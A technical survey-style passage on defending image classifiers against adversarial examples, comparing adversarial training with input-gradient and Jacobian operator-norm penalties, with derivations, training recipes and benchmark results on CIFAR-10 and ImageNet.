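If $\kappa$ varies with the weights, the minimizer may not lie on the ridge path. Suppose there are two independent features, both with variance 1. The first is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The second is $2$ or $-2$ with probability 1/8 each, and zero otherwise. The true weights are $(1,1)$ and there is no noise. Ridge regression gives the two features equal weights at every $\lambda$. Adversarial training at $\varepsilon=1$ would give $(0.5,\,0.5)$ if the features were Gaussian with the same variances, but here it gives $(0.57,\,0.50)$. The second weight shrinks more because an error in it affects only a quarter of the examples, and so adds less to the mean absolute residual than an equal error in the first weight.

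The inputs in this example are symmetric around zero, and Ribeiro and colleagues expect adversarial training to give approximately the same solution as ridge under that condition. The approximation is reasonable here, but it is not exact even with unlimited data. An exact match requires the average of $\text{sign}(r)\,x$ at the solution to be a multiple of the average of $r\,x$. At weights $(0.5,\,0.5)$, the first average is $(0.75,\,0.5)$ and the second is $(0.5,\,0.5)$, so the first is not a multiple of the second.

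The same comparison works on a finite training set, which is never exactly Gaussian. After fitting ridge regression with the $\lambda$ from the formula, one can compute the averages of $\text{sign}(r_i)\,x_i$ and $r_i\,x_i$ over the training examples. If these averages are nearly proportional, and the ratio of the mean absolute residual to the root mean square residual is close to 0.80, the ridge weights nearly solve the adversarial problem. Otherwise, the reweighting algorithm solves it directly, using a few times the compute of one ridge fit.

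## Penalizing the input gradient in a deep network

Unlike a linear model, a deep network has no closed-form expression for its worst-case loss. Near any given input, however, the loss is approximately linear, and applying the dual-norm argument to this approximation gives a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. On ImageNet, training with this penalty has reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in 63% of the training time.

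### The first-order approximation

Fix the network's weights and one labelled example, and write $\ell(x)$ for the loss at the input $x$. The input gradient $g=\nabla_x\ell(x)$ lists the derivative of the loss with respect to each input. For a small change $\Delta$,

$$\ell(x+\Delta)\approx\ell(x)+g\cdot\Delta .$$

By the definition of the dual norm, the largest value of $g\cdot\Delta$ over all changes of norm at most $\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon\|g\|_*$, so

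$$\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\Delta)\ \approx\ \ell(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_* .$$

This is the linear calculation with $g$ in place of $\beta$, so the worst changes have the same form. For an $\ell_p$ limit with $p>1$, Lyu, Huang and Liang showed in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) that the worst change to input $j$ is $\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g_j)\,(|g_j|/\|g\|_q)^{q-1}$, where $1/p+1/q=1$.

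*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) bounds the error of the approximation for smooth losses. If the loss gradients at any two inputs differ by at most $C$ times the distance between the inputs, and perturbations have $\ell_2$ norm at most $\varepsilon$, the error is at most $C\varepsilon^2/2$. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore halves the penalty but divides this bound by four.

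In linear regression, the input gradient has dual norm $2|r|\,\|\beta\|_*$, where $r$ is the residual. The first-order approximation to the worst-case loss is therefore $r^2+2\varepsilon|r|\,\|\beta\|_*$, while the exact worst-case loss is $(|r|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*)^2$. The approximation drops $\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2$, the only term that remains when the model fits the data exactly. The gradient penalty is then zero, however large the weights are. When there are more features than examples, every interpolator minimizes the gradient-penalized loss, whereas adversarial training at a small radius selects the minimum-norm interpolator.

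### Checking the approximation on logistic regression

For logistic regression, the exact worst-case loss at margin $m$ is $\log(1+e^{-m+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*})$. The input gradient of the ordinary loss has dual norm $p\,\|\beta\|_*$, where $p=1/(1+e^m)$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. The first-order approximation is therefore

$$\log(1+e^{-m})+\varepsilon\,p\,\|\beta\|_* .$$

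At margin 1, the ordinary loss is 0.313 and $p$ is 0.269.

| Largest shift $\varepsilon\lVert\beta\rVert_*$ | Exact worst-case loss | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.448 |
| 2 | 1.313 | 0.851 |

The approximation is too low because the logistic loss is convex, so the loss rises more steeply as the adversary lowers the margin. When a shift of 2 moves the margin from 1 to −1, the size of the slope grows from 0.269 to 0.731, but the approximation uses 0.269 for the whole distance. To match the exact loss, the penalty would have to be 1.2 times as strong for a shift of 0.5 and 1.9 times as strong for a shift of 2.

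Deep classifiers usually minimize cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss to many classes and is convex in the network's outputs. Where those outputs change linearly with the input, the first-order penalty therefore again understates the worst-case loss. Where the network is curved, the penalty can be too low or too high.

The approximation can fail completely for very confident models. Suppose an example lies at distance 0.1 from the boundary and the radius is 0.2, so an adversary can always flip the prediction. With $\|\beta\|_*=10$, the margin is 1 and the shift is 2, as in the last row of the table. Multiplying all the weights by 10 doesn't move the boundary, but it raises the margin to 10 and the shift to 20. The exact worst-case loss rises from 1.31 to 10.0, while the approximation falls from 0.85 to 0.001. On separable data, the gradient-penalized logistic loss can therefore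 approach zero at any radius, unlike the exact worst-case loss.

Training need not end up there. In this example, the penalized loss first rises from 0.69 at zero weights to 0.87 as the weights grow, which creates a barrier for gradient descent starting from small weights. Label smoothing, which assigns a little of the target probability to the wrong classes, also helps because it raises the loss for extremely confident predictions.

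### Training with the penalty

As in a linear model, the penalty on the gradient uses the dual of the norm that limits the adversary, so an $\ell_\infty$ adversary leads to an $\ell_1$ penalty. Gong and colleagues show that if the adversary may instead change each patch of an image by at most $\varepsilon$ in $\ell_2$ norm, the penalty is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's $\ell_2$ norms on the individual patches.

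Many papers square the norm, which corresponds to a different adversary. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, replace the fixed radius with a cost $\|\Delta\|^2/(2\lambda)$ that the adversary pays for a change of any size. To first order, the best change has size $\lambda\|g\|_*$, and the resulting penalty is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|g\|_*^2$. If one example has gradient norm 1 and another has 4, this adversary moves the steeper example four times as far, and its penalty is 16 times as large instead of 4 times. The squared penalty thus has no single matching radius, and one has to tune $\lambda$. (For the unsquared penalty, Finlay and Oberman print a weight of one over the radius, but their own derivation gives the radius itself.)

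**Double backpropagation.** Backpropagation computes derivatives by working backwards through a network from the loss. Training with the penalty uses it twice for each batch of examples:

1. Run the network on the batch and compute each example's loss.
2. Backpropagate to the inputs to get each example's $g$, and keep a record of this computation.
3. Add $\varepsilon\|g\|_*$ to each example's loss and take the average.
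4. Backpropagate to the weights through both the network and the recorded gradient computation.

Step 2 differentiates the sum of the losses over the batch, because averaging them would divide every input gradient by the batch size. If the code divides pixel values by a standard deviation $\sigma$ before they enter the network, the radius in the network's units is $\varepsilon/\sigma$.

**Finite differences.** Step 4 requires second derivatives, which Finlay and Oberman avoid by measuring the slope directly. Finlay, Calder and colleagues had used the same device in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (2018). Let $d$ be the worst direction, $\text{sign}(g)$ or $g/\|g\|_2$, and let $h$ be a small step. Then

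$$\|g\|_*\approx\frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h}.$$

The code treats $d$ as a constant when it differentiates with respect to the weights. This loses no accuracy to first order, because $d$ already maximizes $g\cdot d$, so a small change in $d$ does not affect the maximum.

Substituting this estimate into the penalized loss gives

$$\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{h}\Big)\ell(x)+\frac{\varepsilon}{h}\,\ell(x+hd).$$

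With $h=\varepsilon$, this is the loss at the one-step adversarial example, so one-step adversarial training is a gradient penalty computed with a coarse finite difference. With $h=2\varepsilon$, it is the equal mixture of ordinary and adversarial loss that Goodfellow and colleagues used, with an attack radius of $2\varepsilon$.

A pass is one run forwards or backwards through the network. Ordinary training takes two passes per batch, and adversarial training with $K$ attack steps takes $2K+2$. Penalizing the input gradient with finite differences takes four, the same as one-step adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, count five for double backpropagation and measure the time per batch for a large image classifier.

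| Training | Passes per batch | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty, double backpropagation | 5 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, 3 attack steps | 8 | 2.94 |

Training with the penalty therefore takes more computation than one-step adversarial training and less than two-step. It takes much less than the versions of adversarial training that use seven or more steps, but only modestly less than three-step training.

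### Early work on small images

The computation needed for second derivatives delayed the use of input-gradient penalties. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, wanted to penalize the derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs, but this took too much computation, so they penalized each layer's derivatives with respect to the layer before it. On the MNIST digits, their penalty raised the average size of the change needed to fool the network by 8% to 27%, depending on the architecture. Three of the four networks made more errors on unchanged digits with the penalty. The error rate of one of them, a convolutional network, rose from 0.9% to 1.2%.

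Lyu and colleagues avoided second derivatives by training on inputs shifted by the perturbation that most increases the loss to first order, which roughly doubles the training time. They did not compare this with an explicit penalty. *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016) then presented an efficient backpropagation-style algorithm for a wide range of exact gradient penalties.

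Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun had introduced in 1991 to improve ordinary accuracy. They penalized the squared $\ell_2$ norm of the input gradient on three sets of small images of digits and letters, and compared this with one-step adversarial training at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3. Against adversarial examples made to fool other networks, the penalized networks usually did better than adversarially trained ones at radii above 0.3, and sometimes slightly worse below it. But they seemed vulnerable to attacks that used their own gradients. Ross and Doshi-Velez had chosen $\lambda$ for its performance on examples made to fool other networks, so the comparison was biased towards the kind of attack on which the penalty did well. On house-number photographs,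 combining the penalty with adversarial training protected better than either alone.

### Matching curves at a small radius

The approximation predicts that a gradient penalty and one-step adversarial training produce similar networks. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained many copies of one convolutional network with six methods, each at a range of strengths:

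- a penalty on the $\ell_1$ norm of the input gradient, and one on its $\ell_2$ norm;
- an equal mixture of ordinary loss and loss under a one-step attack, with an $\ell_\infty$ or an $\ell_2$ limit;
- adversarial training with seven steps of projected gradient descent;
- the cross-Lipschitz penalty, which acts on the gradients of differences between class scores.

In the equal mixture, the loss on the attacked input has weight one half, so an attack of radius $\varepsilon$ corresponds to a penalty of weight $\varepsilon/2$. With this conversion, the curves for the $\ell_1$ penalty and the $\ell_\infty$ attack matched closely in average gradient norm, accuracy, and the share of inputs on which an attack changed the prediction. The curves for the $\ell_2$ penalty and the $\ell_2$ attack also matched. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues plotted accuracy against vulnerability, every method except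 the cross-Lipschitz penalty, including seven-step adversarial training, gave nearly the same trade-off.

The test attack used several gradient steps, but its radius was only 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255. The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about six times as large. The experiment is good evidence that the gradient accounts for most of the vulnerability at small radii, but it does not establish whether the same is true at 8/255.

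The choice between the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ penalties made almost no difference, which is surprising given how much ridge and the lasso differ. Across the trained networks, the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient was nearly proportional to its average $\ell_2$ norm, so reducing one reduced the other. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect this whenever the gradient's entries behave like uncorrelated random numbers of equal variance. The two penalties then differ mainly in scale, and for $d$ inputs, an $\ell_2$ radius of $\sqrt d$ times the $\ell_\infty$ radius gives a comparable penalty.

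They also found that larger images make networks more vulnerable. With standard random initial weights, each entry of the gradient shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$, so the $\ell_1$ norm of all $d$ entries grows like $\sqrt d$. After training on CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side, the gradient norms still grew with $\sqrt d$, and stronger adversarial training gradually removed the effect. In the same experiments, the average gradient norm fell on the training images during training but rose on the test images, which is a weakness of any method that controls gradients only at the training examples.

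### The gap at larger radii

Finlay and Oberman compared the squared penalty with seven-step adversarial training at larger radii. The penalty used the $\ell_1$ norm and finite differences. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with four methods, including one that uses no gradients, and kept the most successful result for each image.

| Training | Error, original images | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Hours |
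|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% | 2.1 |
| Penalty, $\lambda=0.1$ | 6.5% | 24.9% | 70.4% | 5.2 |
| Penalty, $\lambda=1$ | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, radius 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, radius 8/255 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman call the penalty competitive with adversarial training, which is fair at 2/255, where the stronger penalty is within two points of the best model. At 8/255 it is nearly 13 points behind the model trained for that radius. Adversarial training at 2/255 also beats both penalties in every accuracy column, so the penalty's only advantage here is that it takes half the time.

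The value of $\lambda$ depends on how the gradient norm is scaled. For the $\ell_\infty$ case, Finlay and Oberman divide the direction $\text{sign}(g)$ by $\sqrt d$, so their finite difference estimates $\|g\|_1/\sqrt d$. On CIFAR-10, where $d = 3{,}072$, their $\lambda=1$ therefore corresponds to about 0.0003 in the formula with the plain squared $\ell_1$ norm.

On ImageNet, training with the penalty took 61% to 67% longer than ordinary training and was much less successful. With the stronger of two penalties, the correct class was missing from the network's five best guesses for 53% of images attacked at 2/255 and for 96% at 8/255. The penalty used the $\ell_2$ norm, which does not match the $\ell_\infty$ attack. Finlay and Oberman did not train an adversarial model on ImageNet for comparison because it would have taken too long.

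### Results on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues showed in 2024 that the penalty can come much closer. They used Swin-B, a vision transformer with about 88 million weights, and started from a network that others had already trained in the ordinary way. They then trained it for 100 more epochs (passes through the data) with the loss

$$0.8\,\ell(x)+1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_1,\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{4}{255},\quad\sigma=0.225 .$$

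Training used the data augmentation, label smoothing and optimizer from the best adversarial training recipe of the time, but with a lower learning rate. It used no attacked images.

The main tests used AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), two of its four attacks are versions of projected gradient descent with automatic step sizes and different losses, one searches for the nearest decision boundary, and one uses no gradients. The table gives accuracy in percent.

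| Training of Swin-B | Original images | Radius 1/255 | Radius 2/255 | Radius 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 51.6 |
| Adversarial, 3 steps at 4/255 | 77.2 | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 |

The penalty reaches 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255, with slightly higher accuracy on original images. The gap in robust accuracy narrows to 1.2 points at 2/255 and 0.4 at 1/255, as expected from a first-order approximation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that adversarial training at a smaller radius might have widened these gaps. Under a 100-step attack at radii up to 32/255, the penalized model stays within ten points of the adversarially trained one.

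The weights 0.8 and 1.2 make the penalty, relative to the ordinary loss, 1.5 times as strong as in the first-order formula for the test radius of 4/255. This is equivalent to using a radius of 6/255 in the formula. Raising the ratio of the weights to 2.3 and training for 30 more epochs increased robust accuracy to 52.5% and lowered accuracy on original images to about 76.2%. The extra strength is consistent with the logistic example, where the first-order penalty also had to be stronger to match the exact loss. In practice, $\varepsilon$ is therefore a starting value for the penalty weight, and values up to about twice as large are also worth trying.

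A network can look robust only because its gradients are misleading. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked for this. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based parts raised its success rate by only 0.02 points, and adding further attacks raised it by 0.08. Adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained model were less effective against the gradient-penalized model than a direct attack, leaving 63.6% accuracy instead of 54%. If the penalty had hidden the useful gradients, the transferred examples should have worked better than the direct attack.

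One-step adversarial training is the natural method to compare with the gradient penalty, since it needs one pass fewer. With a random starting point for each attack, it performed about as well at first, but its robustness collapsed after about 43 epochs. At epoch 57 the model classified 52% of images correctly against the one-step attack it had trained on, but fewer than 10% against a 100-step attack. Training with the gradient penalty did not collapse in this way.

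The penalty also works alongside adversarial training. After one further epoch with the penalty computed at adversarial examples, the adversarially trained model reached 56.5% robust accuracy, 0.4 points more than before, but its accuracy on original images fell by 0.6 points. Ten further epochs with the penalty computed at inputs with random noise added improved the model trained with the penalty alone by 0.4 points.

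On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, a smaller network reached 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack with the penalty and 42.1% with adversarial training. The penalized network was 8 points more accurate on original images. The comparison may favor the penalty, because the adversarially trained model is labeled as trained at radius 4/255, half the test radius.

In robust image classifiers, large input gradients concentrate on the edges of objects, whereas in ordinary ones they look like noise. To test whether this pattern itself makes a network robust, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained Swin-B so that the input gradient of a class score pointed in the same direction as a map of the image's edges, without penalizing the gradient's size. The model reached 35.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, about 60% of the adversarially trained model's figure. Training did not converge when they used the gradient of the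 loss instead, and when they used absolute values it converged but did not produce a robust network.

### Why smooth activations matter

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of the difference from earlier results to the activation function, the simple nonlinear function that a network applies to the values in each layer. Many older networks use ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at $z=0$. Swin uses GeLU, which resembles ReLU but whose slope changes gradually. SiLU, $z/(1+e^{-z})$, is also smooth.

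They tested the explanation on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, by replacing its ReLUs with GeLU or SiLU. After three epochs of ordinary training to recover from the change, they trained each version for 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or three-step adversarial training. Each cell gives the percent accuracy on original images, then under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
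|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9 / 6.8 | 59.5 / 31.6 |
| GeLU | 60.3 / 30.0 | 59.3 / 32.6 |
| SiLU | 61.8 / 30.6 | 60.6 / 33.4 |

Smooth activations raised the penalized network's robust accuracy by more than 23 points, but the adversarially trained network's by less than two. With a smooth activation, the penalized network came within three points of the adversarially trained one.

To see the problem in a single unit, suppose the loss is the output of one ReLU, $\max(0,\,wx+b)$. Its input gradient is $w$ when $wx+b$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. A small change in $b$ almost never alters this gradient, so the derivative of the penalty with respect to $b$ is zero. This derivative therefore gives no information about how close the unit is to switching on, although a small change to $x$ may switch it. With SiLU, the slope varies with $wx+b$, so the derivative does contain that information.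 Adversarial training avoids the problem because it evaluates the loss at the changed input, where the unit has already switched.

The experiment shows only that ReLU fails under one recipe at one strength. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues and Finlay and Oberman trained ReLU networks without collapse, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested at a much smaller radius, and Finlay and Oberman used finite differences, which detect units that switch within the step $h$. Smooth networks can fail too. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that training also crashed with a non-adaptive optimizer or too high an initial learning rate, because the size of the gradient changes drastically in the first epochs. They used a low initial learning rate, a penalty weight that rose gradually over five epochs, and an optimizer from the Adam family, which adapts the step size for each weight.

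### Gradient penalties in 2026

The standard test has not changed since that experiment. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 30 ImageNet models at 4/255 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack. The leaderboard includes the gradient-penalized Swin-B, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports new measurements of it and other models on the same 1,000 validation images.

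| Model | Weights (millions) | Original images | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, gradient penalty (2024) | 88 | 79.1% | 53.1% |
| Swin-B, adversarial training (2022) | 88 | 75.3% | 38.8% |
| XCiT-L12, adversarial training (2022) | 104 | 75.8% | 49.6% |
| ConvNeXt-S, adversarial training (2023) | 50 | 75.0% | 53.6% |

With 1,000 images, the sampling error of each robust accuracy is about 1.6 points, so the penalized Swin-B and the ConvNeXt-S are tied under attack, and the Swin-B is more accurate on original images. The training recipe also matters. The older adversarially trained Swin-B is 14 points less robust than the penalized one, but adversarial training with the recipe that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used as their baseline came out ahead of the penalty. A gradient penalty with a good recipe can therefore beat adversarial training with a poor one, so isolating the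 effect of the penalty requires comparing the two methods under the same recipe. Larger adversarially trained models do better still. Swin-L, a bigger version of the same architecture, reached 59.6% in the 2024 measurements.

A method from August 2026 removes input derivatives altogether. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, start from the fact that ReLU subtracts the negative part of a layer's values $z$. If $v$ is this negative part scaled to length 1, then

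$$\max(0,z)=z-v\,(v\cdot z).$$

Johnson and Rim multiply each hidden layer's $v$ by the transposed weight matrices of that layer and the layers before it to get one direction in input space per hidden layer. They penalize the network's response along these few directions, which they recompute for each input from an ordinary forward pass.

On MNIST, removing these directions from adversarial changes cut the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.4%. Training with the penalty took slightly less computation than three-step adversarial training. It matched the robustness of three-step training for changes with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 2% of the image's, and that of 40-step training up to 1.2%. Adversarial training was more robust to changes larger than these.

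The method works with ReLU networks, for which double backpropagation failed on ImageNet, so it may be an alternative to smooth activations. The evidence is limited to MNIST and very small changes, and Johnson and Rim do not claim that it works on higher-resolution images. The $\ell_1$ gradient penalty with smooth activations is the better-tested choice for a large image classifier.

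## Penalizing the operator norm of the Jacobian

Penalizing the operator norm of the Jacobian limits how far a small change to a training input, in any direction, can move the network's outputs, whereas penalizing the input gradient limits how fast the loss can rise. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved that under strict conditions training with this operator norm penalty is equivalent to a form of adversarial training. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, networks trained with the penalty were about as robust as adversarially trained ones.

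### From the loss to the outputs

A classifier outputs one score per class, also known as a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. By the chain rule, the input gradient is

$$\nabla_x\ell(x)=J(x)^\top u ,$$

where $u$ lists the derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. For cross-entropy, $u$ is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct class. The gradient penalty therefore depends on the Jacobian $J(x)$ only through the single output direction $u$, while the operator norm covers every output direction.

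If the network is exactly linear within the radius, the two quantities enclose the worst-case cross-entropy:

$$\ell(x)+\varepsilon\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_*\ \le\ \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\Delta)\ \le\ \ell(x)+\sqrt2\,\varepsilon\,\|J(x)\|_{\text{op}} .$$

Here the operator norm uses the $\ell_2$ norm on the scores. The lower bound holds because cross-entropy is convex in the scores. The upper bound holds because $\|u\|_2 \le \sqrt2$, so moving the scores a distance $d$ raises the loss by at most $\sqrt2\,d$.

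The two bounds can be far apart. In the earlier example of a very confident classifier, the exact worst-case loss is 10.0 and the lower bound is 0.001. The upper bound is 20 if the two class scores are plus and minus half the margin. The gradient penalty almost vanishes because $u$ is close to zero when the model is confident. The Jacobian of the scores does not contain $u$, so a penalty on it does not shrink in the same way.

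### A global penalty on every layer

For a given input, the ReLU activations of layer $l$ act as a diagonal matrix $D_l(x)$ of ones and zeros. If the weight matrices are $W_1,\dots,W_L$, the Jacobian is

$$J(x)=W_L\,D_{L-1}(x)\,W_{L-1}\cdots D_1(x)\,W_1 .$$

No matrix $D_l(x)$ can lengthen a vector. Writing $\sigma$ for the spectral norm, it follows that at every input

$$\sigma(J(x))\ \le\ \sigma(W_L)\,\sigma(W_{L-1})\cdots\sigma(W_1).$$

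*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (Yoshida and Miyato, 2017) uses this bound to avoid computing the Jacobian. It adds $\frac\lambda2\sum_l\sigma(W_l)^2$ to the training loss. The gradient of each term with respect to $W_l$ is $\lambda\sigma(W_l)uv^\top$, where $v$ is the input direction that the layer stretches most and $u$ is the output direction that $v$ maps to.

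Yoshida and Miyato found $u$ and $v$ by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by $W_l$ and then by $W_l^\top$. Each round stretches the part of the vector along $v$ more than the rest, so the vector turns towards $v$. Since the weights change little between training steps, they started from the previous step's vector and found that one round per step was enough. Weight decay shrinks all the singular values of a matrix, the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions, while their penalty shrinks only the largest.

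Yoshida and Miyato wanted better accuracy on new images and measured it on unperturbed ones. With batches of 4,096 images, their penalty gave the highest accuracy in all four combinations of network and data set that they trained. For example, a VGG network on CIFAR-10 reached 88.5% with the penalty, 86.3% with weight decay, and 87.0% with one-step adversarial training. With batches of 64, weight decay was slightly ahead in two of the four.

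They also argued that adversarial training makes a network insensitive only around the training inputs, while a bound on the weights holds everywhere. The bound does hold everywhere, but it helps only if it is close to the network's actual sensitivity near the data.

### Why the global bound can be loose

According to *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019), the product of the layers' norms is a tight bound only if each layer's most-stretched output lies in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so their combined norm is 1, but the bound is 100.

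Inactive ReLU units widen the gap further. A network that multiplies a number by $c$, applies ReLU, multiplies by $-c$, applies ReLU again and multiplies by $c$ always outputs zero, although the bound is $c^3$. More generally, *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2020) proves that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large norms in all its layers and still be constant.

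Even the exact global Lipschitz constant of a network, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, would be a poor guide to its robustness. Roth and colleagues describe an ideal robust classifier that is nearly constant around each class and changes sharply in the empty space between classes, which makes its Lipschitz constant very large. Liang and Huang prove that if inputs from different classes are always more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, a network can have perfect robust accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$ and an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant.

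Researchers still use the product because computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) notes. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still gives the product as the basic bound. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) checks how loose the product is by comparing it with the largest Jacobian norm at a sample of inputs, which is a lower bound on the constant.

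In experiments, layer norms are also a poor guide to robustness. Liang and Huang compared convolutional networks from three kinds of adversarial training with ordinarily trained ones, and the robust networks had similar or larger layer norms. Penalties that reduced the norms improved ordinary accuracy but slightly lowered robustness. They also ran AutoAttack on other researchers' CIFAR-10 network, whose layers cannot lengthen any vector. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, its accuracy was 8.4%, compared with 59.5% for the best defences of the time. That test is harsh because the layers limit stretching in the $\ell_2$ norm, and a change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values of an image has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74.

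*DREG* (2026) proposes a compromise that penalizes each layer's derivative separately, including the slope of its activation function. This concentrates the penalty on layers that are steep at the data. It does not account for how well the stretching directions of successive layers line up, so a penalty on the whole Jacobian is more exact.

### Penalizing the Jacobian at each training example

Roth and colleagues penalize the spectral norm of the whole Jacobian at each training input. They add $\frac\lambda2\sigma(J(x_i))^2$ to the loss of example $i$, which makes the penalty data-dependent. Power iteration works here too, and it never needs the Jacobian written out as a matrix:

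1. Draw a random vector $v$ of length 1 with the shape of an input.
2. Compute $J(x)v$ in a forward pass, and scale the result to length 1 to get $u$.
3. Compute $J(x)^\top u$ in a backward pass, and scale the result to length 1 to get a new $v$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and take the length of $J(x)v$ as the estimate of $\sigma(J(x))$.

Suppose the Jacobian is $\text{diag}(3,1)$ and $v$ starts at $(0.71,\,0.71)$. The starting estimate of the norm is 2.24. One round turns $v$ to $(0.994,\,0.110)$ and raises the estimate to 2.98, and a second round raises it to 3.00. Each round multiplies the ratio of the first coordinate to the second by $3^2=9$. If the two singular values were nearly equal, $v$ would turn slowly, but the estimate would still be accurate.

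Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks*, explain how to multiply the Jacobian by a vector $v$ using a forward pass through a ReLU network. They first run the input $x$ and record a one for each unit that is on and a zero for each that is off. Then they run $v$ through the same layers without the constant terms, multiplying by the recorded ones and zeros instead of applying the ReLU. Batch normalization rescales values using the mean and variance of the current batch, which would make one example's output depend on the others, so they hold both statistics fixed during this pass. They found one round of power iteration accurate enough. For a classifier with ten classes, ten backward passes give the whole Jacobian and hence the exact norm, so power iteration saves the most computation when there are many outputs.

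Roth and colleagues also give a second version of the penalty, $\frac\lambda2\|f(x+\varepsilon v)-f(x)\|_2^2$, which they found slightly more stable numerically. Where the network is linear between $x$ and $x+\varepsilon v$, this version equals $\frac{\lambda\varepsilon^2}2\sigma(J(x))^2$. Either version takes about as much computation as adversarial training if it uses as many rounds of power iteration as the attack uses steps, because each round needs the same two passes as one attack step. The global penalty takes far less because one round per layer serves the entire batch.

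### Operator norms that are hard to compute

Here $\|J\|_{p,q}$ is the operator norm for an adversary with an $\ell_p$ limit and scores measured in the $\ell_q$ norm. Roth and colleagues list which of these norms have a simple formula. Each column of the Jacobian corresponds to one input and each row to one output.

| Limit on the input change | Outputs in $\ell_1$ | Outputs in $\ell_2$ | Outputs in $\ell_\infty$ |
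|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | Largest $\ell_1$ norm of a column | Largest $\ell_2$ norm of a column | Largest absolute entry |
| $\ell_2$ | NP-hard | Largest singular value | Largest $\ell_2$ norm of a row |
| $\ell_\infty$ | NP-hard | NP-hard | Largest $\ell_1$ norm of a row |

Computing the operator norm of the Jacobian is NP-hard when input changes are measured in $\ell_\infty$, as is usual for attacks on image classifiers, and score changes in the usual $\ell_2$. One can still run a version of power iteration. For an $\ell_\infty$ limit, step 3 sets $v$ to the signs of $J^\top u$, and for other norms the two steps use the corresponding steepest directions. But this iteration can stop at a value below the true norm.

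For a Jacobian with rows $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, an $\ell_\infty$ limit on the input and the $\ell_2$ norm for the scores, the best direction is $(1,1)$, which moves the scores by $(2,1,1)$, a distance of 2.45. The direction $(1,-1)$ moves them by $(0,1,-1)$, a distance of only 1.41, but the backward step then gives $(1,-1)$ again. About one in five random starts ends at this direction.

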